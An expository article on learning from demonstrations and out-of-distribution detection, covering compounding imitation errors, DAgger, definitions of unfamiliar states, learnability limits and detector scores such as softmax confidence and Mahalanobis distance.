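# Out-of-distribution detection and safe learning from demonstrations

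## Learning from demonstrations and the problem of unfamiliar states

Learning from demonstrations, or imitation learning, is a form of machine learning in which an agent learns a behaviour by copying recorded examples from an expert. Engineers use it when showing the right behaviour is easier than programming it or writing a numerical reward for it, as with steering a car or picking up a cup. A demonstration is a recorded state (the agent's situation at one time step, as encoded for the agent) paired with the action that a human or other trusted expert took there. The agent uses many such pairs to learn a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state, including states that appear in no demonstration.

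A policy learned from demonstrations outputs an action even in states where the demonstrations give no guidance, and nothing marks that action as a guess. Out-of-distribution detection is the part of machine learning concerned with identifying inputs unlike a system's training data. Several safety proposals combine it with learning from demonstrations. The agent follows its learned policy in familiar states, and in unfamiliar ones it stops or consults a mentor, an expert who can tell it what to do in the current state but should be consulted sparingly.

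### Behaviour cloning

The most common way to imitate is behaviour cloning, which treats the task as ordinary supervised prediction. As Foster, Block and Misra (2024) describe it in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, the learner searches a class of candidate policies, such as all the functions a given neural network can compute, for the one that best predicts the expert's actions from the recorded states. The most basic version counts how often a candidate's action differs from the expert's. Practitioners often minimise the log loss instead, which adds up log(1/π(a|s)) over all recorded pairs, where π(a|s) is the probability that candidate policy π gives to the expert's action a in state s. A candidate that gives the expert's action almost no probability therefore has a very large loss.

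*Universal Manipulation Interface* (2024) describes a robot arm that learned in this way to set an espresso cup on a saucer with the handle facing left. Two people collected 305 demonstrations using a hand-held gripper with a camera. The policy maps camera images and the gripper's position and width to a short sequence of gripper movements. The arm succeeded in all 20 trials in the room where the demonstrators had worked, with the cup and saucer in varied starting positions.

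The same researchers trained another model, with a larger vision component, on the same laboratory data and tried it in two new places, an outdoor café table and a black fountain with a film of water running over its top. It failed all 20 trials, and the arm did not even move towards the cup. When they trained on 1,400 demonstrations from 30 locations instead, the arm succeeded in 43 of 60 trials there. It did better on the fountain (21 of 25) than on the café table (22 of 35), although no demonstration showed a black surface and the researchers single out the fountain as plainly out of distribution. The trials are few, but they give reason not to judge by eye what will be unfamiliar to a policy.

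With varied training data, a policy's performance can decline gradually as conditions move further from the demonstrations. In *UMI-3D*, Wang (2026) trained a cup-placing policy on 3,500 demonstrations and ran it 640 times in new surroundings, with 64 pairings of cup and saucer. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.863 for pairings in the training data, 0.788 when either the cup or the saucer was new, and 0.736 when both were. Results were worst with a brown saucer that contrasted poorly with its background. The arm often carried the cup to the right spot and then failed to let go, or set it down beside the saucer. Without a sharp drop in performance, it is hard to say where an agent should stop relying on its policy.

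### How errors compound

The robot at the café table met unfamiliar states because people had carried it there. A policy can also reach unfamiliar states through its own errors, even in the room where the demonstrations took place. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the example of a slightly misaligned grasp. Suppose the gripper closes a centimetre too far to the left and the cup tips. The expert never tipped a cup, so no demonstration shows what to do next. The next action is a guess, and a poor guess takes the arm to a state still further from the demonstrations. This does not happen in image classification, because a wrong label on one photograph does not affect which photograph comes next.

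The classical bound on the damage goes back to earlier work by Ross and Bagnell, and Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate it. Let a task last T steps, let each step cost between 0 and 1, and write J(π) for the expected total cost of the learned policy and J(π*) for the expert's. Let e be the probability that the learned policy departs from the expert's action, averaged over the states that the expert visits. Then

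J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²e.

One factor of T arises because the first mistake can happen at any of T steps. The other comes from the steps after that mistake. A low error on the expert's states does not limit the policy's error off the expert's path, so in the worst case the policy incurs the full cost of 1 at every remaining step. In a task of 100 steps with e = 0.001, 100 independent predictions would contain 0.1 mistakes on average, while the bound permits an extra cost of 10.

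Errors do compound this badly in some problems. Ross and colleagues cite an example from Kääriäinen in which a model learns to predict each item of a sequence from the correct previous item, but at test time must use its own previous prediction instead. For 100 steps and the same e, his formula gives about 4.7 expected mistakes.

Long tasks can also fail for reasons that are easy to mistake for compounding error. Wang had a robot open a sliding door, take out a cup and set it on a saucer. In 40 trials, it opened the door 97.5% of the time, grasped the cup 47.5% of the time and finished the task 5% of the time. Wang attributes the weak grasping to a small and uniform set of 340 demonstrations. In 32.5% of the trials, the arm failed at the last stage because the motion it had learned violated its joint limits.

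### Asking about the learner's own states

As a remedy, Ross and colleagues propose collecting the expert's advice in the states the learner actually reaches. Their algorithm, DAgger (dataset aggregation), starts like behaviour cloning, with a policy fitted to the expert's own runs. The learner then runs that policy and records the states it reaches, including those with tipped cups, and the expert supplies the right action for each. The learner adds these pairs to the existing data, fits a new policy to the full dataset, and repeats the process. At the end, the designer keeps the policy that did best on validation.

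The bound becomes J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTe′ plus a constant, after a number of rounds that grows roughly as uT. Here e′ is the lowest average error that any single policy in the class achieves on the states from all the rounds, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, as when a cup has slid sideways, u is a small constant and the extra cost grows only linearly with T. But u can be as large as T if a single mistake cannot be corrected, such as breaking the cup, and the bound is then again quadratic in T.

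DAgger also carries a risk that the formula leaves out, since a half-trained policy has to reach bad states before the expert can label them with the right actions. This hardly matters in a racing game, one of the original test cases, but it would on a public road. Later variants of the algorithm decide from state to state when the expert should take over.

### When the quadratic cost disappears

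Foster and colleagues showed that much of the gap between cloning and interactive learning came from the choice of loss and from the analysis. Earlier work had usually been taken to show that cloning's shortfall in expected reward, relative to the expert, grows quadratically with the run length T, and that interaction prevents this. Their proof counts runs that contain an error instead of counting errors at each step. Let p be the probability that the policy disagrees with the expert at least once in a run. The learner and the expert act alike until they first disagree, so p is the same whichever of them is in control. The shortfall is then at most R times p, where R is the largest total reward that a run can bring. Minimising the log loss makes p shrink in proportion to log|Π|/n, where n is the number of demonstrated runs and |Π| is the number of candidate policies. T does not appear in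 this rate, so the shortfall grows linearly with T when every step brings a reward, because R is then as large as T, and need not grow with T when the only reward comes at the end.

The result holds only if the expert is deterministic and belongs to the class of candidate policies, and the policy shares its parameters across time steps, as a single neural network does. If each time step has its own separate policy, or the expert acts partly at random, the quadratic dependence returns for tasks with a reward at every step. Under these conditions, asking the expert about the learner's own states brings no general improvement over cloning. However, that comparison counts whole annotated runs. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count single annotated states instead, and show that a DAgger-style learner provably does better by this measure when mistakes are easy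 to recover from. On several simulated control tasks of 1,000 steps, it matched or beat cloning with half as many labels.

Experts rarely act without error, though. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) study an expert whose action is replaced by noise with a fixed probability at each step, while the learner aims to match the expert without the noise. Once the noise rate exceeds roughly 1/T, learning from recorded runs alone can require exponentially many runs in T. This is plausible because, if 5% of steps are wrong, only about one 100-step demonstration in 170 contains no error. Asking the same noisy expert what to do in the states the learner itself reaches reduces the requirement to a polynomial in T.

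Robot actions are often continuous quantities, such as positions and forces, that no learned policy reproduces exactly. The learner therefore differs slightly from the expert from the first step on, and an argument that counts exact agreement no longer applies. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that for smooth, deterministic policies the error in execution can exceed the error on the expert's states by a factor exponential in T. This holds even in stable systems, where disturbances die out. In unstable systems, no method that learns from demonstrations alone can rule out this exponential increase.

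For stable systems, they find two ways around the result. One is to use a less simple policy, such as a diffusion policy (which generates actions by a learned random process) or one that commits to a "chunk" of several actions at a time. The other, which also works in some unstable systems, is to gather demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of states. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) recommends much the same two remedies. Researchers still dispute why chunks help. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) reports the common explanation, that making fewer decisions gives errors fewer chances to build up. But *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) finds that a policy that makes a new decision at every step, using only older observations, performs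 comparably and has the same theoretical reduction in error, so fewer decisions cannot fully explain the benefit.

All these results concern an agent that stays in the environment where the expert gave the demonstrations, so they do not apply to the robot at the café table. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) state in *Learning When to Stop* that if the states the expert would visit in the new environment do not overlap with those in the old one, even infinitely many demonstrations cannot determine the right action in the new one. The agent then needs a way to abstain and to tell when it should.

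### Detectors and their error rates

A detector gives each input an unfamiliarity score and flags the input if the score is above a threshold. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) instead uses a confidence score that is high for normal inputs, and flags inputs that score below a threshold. Its standard example is a car that alerts the driver and hands over control when it meets a scene unlike any in its training.

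The table gives invented scores for 20 familiar inputs and 10 out-of-distribution inputs, which come from a different distribution than the training data.

| Unfamiliarity score | Familiar inputs | Out-of-distribution inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 6 | 0 | 3 |

If the detector flags every score above 3, it flags 3 of the 20 familiar inputs, a false alarm rate of 15%. It accepts 2 of the 10 out-of-distribution inputs as familiar, a miss rate of 20%. A higher threshold would lower the false alarm rate and raise the miss rate.

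Researchers use two further measures to compare detectors without having to choose a threshold for each one. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random out-of-distribution input scores as more unfamiliar than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The table contains 200 such pairs, and the out-of-distribution input has the higher score in 181 of them, counting ties as half, so the AUROC is 0.905. FPR95 is the miss rate at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs. Here that means flagging only scores above 4, which accepts 19 of the 20 familiar inputs and 4 of the 10 out-of-distribution inputs, so the FPR95 is 40%. FPR stands for "false positive rate", and a miss counts as a false positive because the convention, which Yang and colleagues share, is to treat familiar inputs as the positive class.

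The detector's AUROC is above 0.9, close to the perfect score of 1, but it misses four in ten unfamiliar inputs when its threshold is set so that it seldom interrupts the mentor in familiar states. AUROC does not show this miss rate because it summarises performance over all thresholds, and an agent has to act using a single threshold.

### The argument for asking or stopping

The case for an agent that asks or stops in unfamiliar states has three premises and a conclusion:

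1. The learned policy is reliable near the demonstrated states.
2. The agent can tell when it is not near them.
3. It then has a safe alternative, such as asking a mentor or stopping.
4. So the agent acts safely.

The robot that placed all 20 cups in its own laboratory gives the first premise some support. The results on continuous actions are a reason for caution, because they show that an agent can have low error on the expert's states and still drift away from them. Some formal guarantees for agents that ask a mentor include the premise as an explicit assumption about distances between states.

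The third premise may not always hold. Goel and colleagues require that an imitator that can stop should rarely do so in the training environment, and that in the new environment it should do little worse than the expert until it stops. Neither requirement covers what happens afterward. Their example is a car trained on dry roads that pulls over in a blizzard, which is fine if there is a verge to pull onto, but a car that stopped in a moving lane would meet the requirements equally well. Asking a mentor has a similar weakness, since the answer helps only if it arrives before the agent has to act.

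Out-of-distribution detection is a way to satisfy Premise 2. The algorithm of Goel and colleagues does this by comparing the agent's policy with a few others that fit the demonstrations equally well, and stopping at the first state where any of them disagrees. It needs recordings of the states the expert visits in the new environment to choose those other policies. An agent with only its original demonstrations has to rely on a score and a threshold, and a miss is much worse than a false alarm. A false alarm only makes the agent ask the mentor a needless question. After a miss, the agent carries on with an action that no demonstration supports, and the mentor doesn't get a chance to correct it.

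## What it means for a state to lie outside the training distribution

An agent that stops or asks for help in unfamiliar states needs a test it can apply to one state at a time. The training distribution is the probability distribution from which the demonstrated states came. Researchers use "outside the training distribution" in at least five senses, so a test based on it has to specify which one, because a state can be outside in one sense and inside in another.

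### Five readings

Under the strictest definition, a state lies outside the training distribution if it has zero probability. When states are continuous, such as images with real-valued pixels, every individual state has zero probability, so the definition has to use the distribution's support, the smallest closed set that contains all the probability. This definition works poorly when the data are noisy. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, point out that even slight Gaussian noise in an image collection makes the density positive for every possible image. A photograph of a motorway would then lie inside the support of coffee-cup demonstrations.

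The low-density reading instead counts a state as outside if its density, the probability per unit of volume around it, falls below a threshold. The threshold is often set so that 95% of the probability lies inside, which leaves 5% of genuine training states outside. In high dimensions, this reading can also count a state as inside when it is unlike nearly all the training data. For example, nearly all draws from a standard Gaussian distribution with 10,000 dimensions land about 100 units (the square root of 10,000) from the centre, but the density is highest at the centre. A state there gets the best possible score, although a training set would practically never contain one.

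Taken literally, "out-of-distribution" means drawn from another distribution, so it describes where a state came from. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) define the task as guessing whether each test input came from the training distribution or from another one mixed with it. Two identical states can come from different distributions. A picture of a bare white table may come from the laboratory or from a café, and no measure of density or distance can tell the two apart. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) judge popular detectors by this definition and find that they measure something else, such as a classifier's uncertainty about its label, which may be low even for an airplane shown to a classifier trained only on cats and dogs.

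A state can also be outside the training distribution because it is far, in some chosen distance, from every state for which the agent knows the expert's action. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls a situation unfamiliar if it is not similar to any of the agent's prior experiences, and models similarity as a distance between states. Frequency doesn't matter under this definition, so a single record of a tipped cup makes similar tipped cups familiar, whereas a density threshold would probably flag them all. The familiar region also grows each time the expert answers a question.

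Finally, a state may count as outside if the policy's action there is wrong, or worse than the expert's by more than some tolerance. Yang and colleagues give a similar definition alongside their main one, describing inputs to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize". Under this definition, what counts as outside depends on the policy as well as the data, so it can differ between two policies trained on the same demonstrations. The robot arm trained in 30 locations usually succeeded on the black fountain, so its actions there were mostly good enough, however unusual the images were. Conversely, a badly fitted policy can be wrong in a state that the demonstrators visited often.

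### Neighbouring tasks

Several other detection tasks have similar names, and Yang and colleagues distinguish them by the kind of change to detect and by what else the system must do. Anomaly detection defines what is normal and flags any departure from it. A departure may be only in appearance, such as a surface defect on a factory part, or in category, such as a steak shown to a hot-dog detector. Li and colleagues add that an anomaly may come from a low-density region of the training distribution, so it doesn't necessarily mean the distribution has changed.

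Novelty detection is the task of finding inputs that fit none of the training categories. Its users usually want to keep these inputs for further learning rather than treat them as faults. Open-set recognition also requires classifying the known inputs correctly. In one standard test, a model trained on six of the ten handwritten digits must classify those six and reject the other four.

In image classification, out-of-distribution detection is the same problem as open-set recognition but is tested differently. To test out-of-distribution detection, researchers train a classifier on one dataset, such as the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and check whether the detector rejects images from a second dataset that shares no categories with the first. Outlier detection is less closely related, because it receives all the data at once and picks out the odd items, for instance to clean a dataset,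 whereas an agent in the middle of a task has no complete dataset to search.

Yang and colleagues say that for most machine-learning tasks, "distribution" should refer to the labels. Most researchers in the field therefore try to detect semantic shift, meaning new classes for which the training data gives no right answer. They expect a classifier to handle covariate shift, a change in what inputs look like that leaves the right answers unchanged. Yang and colleagues make exceptions for game-playing agents that cannot transfer to another environment and for high-risk uses such as medical images, where a model should refuse any input that deviates from its training data.

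### Hard cases

The table shows whether the state in each of five cases is outside the training distribution under each of the five readings. For the zero-probability reading, camera noise is ignored, and 3.1 mm spots on the X-ray are assumed to occur in the training distribution but to be missing from the training data by chance.

| Case | Zero probability | Low density | From another distribution | Far in a chosen distance | Learned action wrong |
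|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare but demonstrated state | No | Yes | No | No | Only if the policy fits it badly |
| New lighting, same right action | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on the distance | Depends on the policy |
| Known objects in a new combination | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on the distance | Depends on the policy |
| Same appearance, opposite action | No | No | Not from the states alone | No | Yes |
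| X-ray spot of 3.1 mm when 3 mm is known and risk jumps between them | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Suppose one demonstration in 305 shows a cup lying on its side. A density threshold flags that state, so the agent asks the mentor a question the mentor has already answered. Asking is still somewhat reasonable, because one demonstration contributes only about a 305th of the training loss and the policy may have learned little from it.

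When an agent trained to reach for a cup encounters new lighting, every pixel changes, so the scene is far from the training data if distance is measured between raw images. The lighting has no effect on a distance measured between cup positions and handle angles. Neither distance is enough to decide whether the agent should stop, because one policy may ignore the new lighting while another reaches for a shadow.

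A state can also be new only in how it combines familiar objects. For example, some demonstrations may show cups on saucers and others a laptop on the table, but none a cup above a laptop. A density model that treats the objects as independent multiplies two ordinary probabilities and does not flag the scene. A distance that compares scenes object by object may also find a close match. The new combination hardly matters if the task is to set the cup down beside the laptop, but it matters a great deal if the policy lowers the cup straight down onto the laptop.

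A detector that uses only the state cannot detect that the same scene now calls for the opposite action. Suppose the owner of the espresso cup now wants the handle to face right instead of left. The camera image is the same as in training, so any score computed from it is also the same, and the policy still turns the handle left. This is neither covariate shift nor a new class, because the inputs and possible actions have not changed. The only fix is to add the missing fact, here the owner's instruction, to the state.

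The X-ray case comes from Plaut and colleagues. A spot of 3 mm and a spot of 3.1 mm would normally carry similar risk, so a doctor's decision about one is a good guide to the other. If risk jumps just above 3 mm, that is no longer true, even though the spots differ by only 0.1 mm. They reply that a more nuanced encoding would treat the two spots as dissimilar. That is correct, but somebody has to know about the jump to build such an encoding. An earlier paper, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), allows any encoding of the agent's situation and does not require the agent to know which encoding has the right property. An encoding with that property must still exist, and the agent's comparisons between states must reflect it.

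A demonstration learner needs to know where its learned action is wrong. It cannot check this directly, because the check requires the mentor's action in the present state, which is what it would be asking for. It needs a proxy that it can compute from its data, and distance from the demonstrated states suits this purpose best. A learner that uses distance does not ask again about a rare state that the mentor has already handled. Unlike low density or foreign origin, distance also limits how bad a mistake can be, under the assumption of local generalisation, which says that the loss from using the mentor's action from a nearby state is at most a constant times the distance. A distance rule fails wherever nearby states need different actions, as with the X-ray.

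Most out-of-distribution detectors for images aim to spot new classes. The labels in a set of demonstrations are actions, however, and a new road does not bring a new class of steering angle. A detector that spots new classes well may therefore be of limited use to a steering policy, which can fail in rain or low sun on an ordinary road.

### Errors that overlap makes unavoidable

Whichever reading a designer adopts, a detector needs assumptions beyond its training data. The simplest argument for this concerns the origin of states:

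1. Some states can come either from the training distribution or from another one.
2. A detector with a fixed threshold gives the same verdict whenever it receives the same state.
3. So on those states, it must either raise false alarms or miss.

Suppose training states are spread evenly between 0 and 10 on some scale, and states from a new environment are spread evenly between 8 and 18. A fifth of each group lies between 8 and 10. No matter how the detector divides that range, its false alarm rate and miss rate add up to at least 20%.

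The best division also depends on how often the agent meets the new environment. If 10% of its states come from there, accepting the whole stretch misclassifies 2% of all states, while flagging it misclassifies 18%. If 90% come from there, the figures swap. The demonstrations contain no information about this share. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) prove a formal version of this point in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* They consider a class of detectors in which some make almost no errors on familiar inputs and others make almost none on foreign inputs. If the two distributions overlap, no algorithm can reliably learn the best detector in the class from familiar data alone.

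Garov and Chaudhuri assume that the learner is given the share in advance. The learner can then sometimes find the best available detector even where the distributions overlap, though that detector still makes errors.

### Re-encoding the same data

Low density seems to avoid the problem of origin, because it asks only how probable a state is. Le Lan and Dinh argue that it fails even for someone who knows the training distribution exactly and has unlimited data:

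1. Whether a situation is unusual depends on the situation and not on the numbers that record it.
2. An invertible re-encoding keeps all the information about a situation but changes the densities.
3. Some re-encoding gives the states almost any density ranking one likes.
4. So density alone does not settle which situations are unusual.

The second premise is a standard formula. If f is the re-encoding, the new density at f(x) is the old density at x divided by the factor by which f stretches volume near x. Suppose a state is a number between 0 and 2, with density 0.9 below 1 and 0.1 above it. If f stretches the lower half to 18 times its length and keeps the upper half the same length, the lower half's density falls to 0.05 and the upper half's stays at 0.1. The lower half is now less dense than the upper half, though it still contains 90% of the probability.

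For the third premise, Le Lan and Dinh prove that if the original density is positive throughout a convex space, a re-encoding can make the density match any continuous score that stays above some positive minimum. In two or more dimensions, a re-encoding can even swap the densities of a normal and an abnormal state without changing the overall distribution.

Cameras and image compression re-encode the world in ways that nobody designed for detection, though Le Lan and Dinh concede that nobody chooses encodings to fool a detector either. In their example, nearly all the pixels in an image are shades of black, about one in a thousand is white, and one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. A person would pick out the white pixels, but a density threshold flags only the dark grey ones. This is because the black pixels occupy a region of colour space a thousand times larger than the white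 ones, so black and white have equal density.

A detector can score a state by the ratio of its training density to its density under a second, background distribution. Re-encoding the states multiplies both densities by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. But the designer has to supply the background distribution, which amounts to a guess about where unusual states come from.

The argument also depends on the first premise and on positive density everywhere. Le Lan and Dinh discuss a rival account that assumes separate supports and attributes the known failures of density models to errors in estimating the density. Re-encoding does not move a state into or out of the support, so the zero-probability reading still holds where the supports are separate. Re-encoding can change distances, however. In the stretched example, the states 0.2 and 0.8 go from 0.6 apart to 10.8 apart. A distance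 rule depends on the encoding at least as much as a density rule does, but it at least requires its user to choose the distance openly.

### Similarity and the word "grue"

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made a related point with an invented colour word, "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and examined before some date, say 2030, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. Someone who sorts things by green and blue will count an emerald dug up in 2030 as like the earlier ones if it is green, but someone who sorts by grue will count it as like them only if it is blue.

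A person who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue if examined before the date, and otherwise green) would need a date to define "green", so the date in the definition of "grue" does not show that "grue" is artificial. The observations fit both vocabularies equally well.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give a numerical example. An unknown rule assigns one of 19 values to each of the numbers 0 to 18, and a learner has seen that 4 gives 4, 8 gives 8 and 11 gives 11. The 19¹⁶ rules that fit these observations are split equally among the 19 possible values for the input 0. For instance, "return the input" gives 0, while a cubic formula that also fits gives 9. Preferring the simpler rule does not by itself determine which to choose, because a rule's length depends on the language in which it is written. Ebtekar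 and colleagues recommend favouring rules that are easy to reach from the information one already has.

The encoding is the vocabulary a demonstration learner uses to describe states. X-ray spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres are neighbours if the encoding records their size, but they fall into different groups if it records only whether a spot exceeds a danger threshold that lies between the two sizes. Medical knowledge is a good reason to prefer the second encoding, but the distances between recorded spots are not, because they depend on the encoding already chosen.

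### What training data alone can teach

More demonstrations might seem to make up for a poor choice of assumptions. Fang and colleagues study whether they can. They call detection learnable for a collection of possible worlds, each consisting of a training distribution and a foreign one, if a single algorithm approaches the best detector in its class in every one of those worlds as the training data grows. Their negative results rest on reasoning of this kind:

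1. The learner sees only draws from the training distribution.
2. Any finite set of draws is compatible with many worlds.
3. Some of these worlds require opposite verdicts on the same unseen state.
4. So if the collection is broad enough, no algorithm does well in all of its worlds.

For example, if the recorded states are 1, 2 and 3, then 2.5 may be a state within the training distribution that the demonstrators happened to miss, or it may be where all the out-of-distribution states lie. Recording more states narrows the gaps, but in some environments the out-of-distribution states fit into the gaps that remain.

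Fang and colleagues prove that detection remains unlearnable even when overlap is ruled out. Their result covers the set of all worlds with separate supports and holds under three mild conditions on the class of detectors: it can flag any given input, it has no limit on how many inputs a detector can accept, and its VC dimension is finite. VC dimension is the largest number of points that a class can label in every possible way, and a finite value normally guarantees that ordinary supervised learning succeeds. For fully connected neural networks, detection over these worlds is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet that condition, but the exception is of little practical help because even a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels has 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible values.

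Garov and Chaudhuri show that separate supports do not guarantee that out-of-distribution detection is learnable, even if the detectors are unrestricted and the learner may take as many samples as the particular distributions require. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, prove corresponding impossibility results for AUROC, which measures how well a detector ranks inputs by unfamiliarity without setting a threshold.

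These results all concern broad collections of worlds, and detection becomes learnable in narrower ones. Suppose foreign states are known to lie more than some distance τ from the training support. Garov and Chaudhuri's general procedure accepts an input only if it is foreign in none of the worlds that could have produced the data. Under this assumption, that means accepting a state if it lies within τ of a recorded one. This rule never accepts a foreign state, and its false alarms disappear as the recorded states fill the training support. If the designer also knows a limit on how wide that support is, they can determine in advance how many samples suffice.

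Separate supports are also enough if either distribution has a density that cannot change too abruptly. Knowing that the training support is convex (has no holes or dents) is not enough in two or more dimensions, but it is if the training distribution also has a density. Fang and colleagues add that detection is learnable when foreign images differ clearly from the training images in both content and style, and they advise against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere.

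The assumption of a gap of τ is reasonable for a robot that someone moves from a laboratory to a café, but not for one that drifts through its own errors, because those errors come in all sizes. A gripper that is a millimetre off reaches states very close to the expert's, and the distance rule accepts them even though the expert would never have produced them. If states are classified by origin, each of these is a missed detection. They are harmless to the agent as long as the expert's action from the neighbouring state still works, which depends on the task and the encoding.

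## How detectors score unfamiliarity, and what each score measures

Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to compute a detector's unfamiliarity score. Most take a network already trained for another task, usually image classification, and use some quantity from it, such as its confidence in a label. That quantity is a proxy for unfamiliarity, so the score works only to the extent that the quantity changes when an input comes from outside the training distribution.

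Li and colleagues define out-of-distribution inputs by their origin. They tested almost every family of scores and concluded that the scores are proxies, and that no refinement will make them directly measure whether an input is out-of-distribution. Other researchers have continued to improve the scores, with some success.

### Confidence in a label

A classifier with K classes ends in K numbers f₁(x), ..., f_K(x), one per class, which researchers call logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

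p_k(x) = exp(f_k(x)) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x)).

The simplest detector uses the maximum softmax probability, which is the highest probability the classifier gives any class, and treats lower values as more unfamiliar. The energy score, E(x) = −log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x)), uses the same logits but also depends on their overall size. Logits of 2, 0 and 0 and logits of 6, 4 and 4 both give the first class a probability of 0.79. Their energies are −2.24 and −6.24, and the first input ranks as more unfamiliar because its energy is higher. The reasoning is that training raises the logits on the inputs it covers, so low logits for every class suggest that training did not cover the input.

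Li and colleagues object that such scores measure uncertainty about the label, which can be high for familiar inputs as well as foreign ones. Many photographs in ImageNet-1k, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, show several objects and have more than one correct label. Networks trained on ImageNet have low confidence on these photographs, although they come from the training distribution. Confidence scores separated them from ImageNet pictures of classes outside the 1,000 (a test set named ImageNet-OOD) with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Similarly, if an expert sometimes passed an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right, a policy learned from those demonstrations will be uncertain in front of every such obstacle, however familiar.

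In another test, a small network trained only on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks as confidently as it labelled real trucks. ImageNet networks were similarly confident about close-up photographs of striped surfaces, and no confidence score separated these photographs from familiar images better than chance. Maximum softmax probability had an average FPR95 of 66.5% across 14 networks and three out-of-distribution datasets.

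A network can also become more confident as an input moves away from its training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove this for ReLU networks, whose units output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function plus a constant. If an input is multiplied by a growing factor α, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves, because the regions are convex and finite in number. From then on, each logit changes linearly with α, and the logit with the largest slope eventually exceeds the others by a margin that grows without limit. With two classes, a margin of 7 gives 99.9% confidence, and as the margin grows, confidence approaches 1. The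 proof holds for almost every direction, provided that no two classes have identical linear functions in a region.

Dividing all the logits by a constant "temperature", a common correction for overconfidence, cannot help here because it only shrinks the largest logit's lead by a fixed factor. The energy score also fails whenever the steepest slope is positive, because the largest logit then grows without limit.

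Pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem does not directly apply to images. Hein and colleagues therefore tried the scaling on random noise. A network trained on CIFAR-10 typically reached 99.9% confidence once the noise was multiplied by 8.1. Even after they forced the pixels back into the valid range, the network gave 99.9% of these images a confidence above 95%. This overconfidence is a flaw of the architecture, because other designs avoid it. In a radial basis function network, the logits are sums of terms that fade with distance from the training points, so each of the K classes gets a probability close to 1/K far from the data.

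Confidence scores also leave out much of what a network computes about an image. The network first represents the image as a list of numbers, its features, and the last layer multiplies these by a matrix of weights to get the logits. A change in the features that the matrix maps to zero leaves all the logits unchanged. ResNet-50, a widely used image network, has 2,048 features, so with 1,000 classes its features can change in at least 1,048 independent directions without affecting any confidence score. *Is Complex Training Necessary for Long-Tailed OOD Detection?* (2026) finds that rare training classes often vary more in such directions than common ones, and recommends detectors that use the features themselves.

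### Distance between features

The best-known feature score uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance relative to how much the training data vary in each direction. The designer runs the training images through the network, records their features, and computes the mean μ_c for each class c and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how widely the features spread in each direction around those means. For a new input with features h, the score is

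D²(x) = min over c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c).

Multiplying by the inverse of Σ reduces the weight of directions in which familiar inputs vary a lot. The k-nearest-neighbour method instead stores the features of all the training images, and its score is the distance from h to the kth closest of them. A demonstration learner can compute these features from the demonstrations it already has.

Suppose a robot's camera images have two features, the position of a cup along a table and the tilt of the gripper. Four demonstrations have the features (−4, −1), (−4, 1), (4, −1) and (4, 1), so the cup was always near one end of the table and the gripper was almost level. The mean is (0, 0), and the variances are 16 for position and 1 for tilt. The table compares three new states, with k = 1 for the nearest-neighbour score.

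| New state | Features | Plain distance to the mean | Mahalanobis distance | Distance to nearest demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup beyond the end, gripper level | (6, 0) | 6 | 1.5 | 2.24 |
| Cup in the middle, gripper tilted | (0, 3) | 3 | 3 | 4.47 |
| Cup in the middle, gripper level | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 4.12 |

The plain distance ranks the far cup as the most unfamiliar. The Mahalanobis distance ranks the tilted gripper higher, because tilt hardly varied in the demonstrations. It also scores a cup in the middle of the table as completely familiar, although no demonstration had one there. This happens because it treats the demonstrations as a single cloud when they form two groups. The nearest-neighbour score detects the gap between them. The robot may still cope with the central cup if its policy interpolates well between the two ends, but none of these scores measures that.

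A further problem is that the length of the feature vector can vary for reasons unrelated to novelty. One such reason is how often a class appeared in training, as *Is Complex Training Necessary for Long-Tailed OOD Detection?* reports for rare classes. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) scales every feature vector to length 1 before computing the means and covariance. On ImageNet, this improved on the ordinary Mahalanobis distance across a large set of networks and consistently beat nearest-neighbour scores, which use the same scaling.

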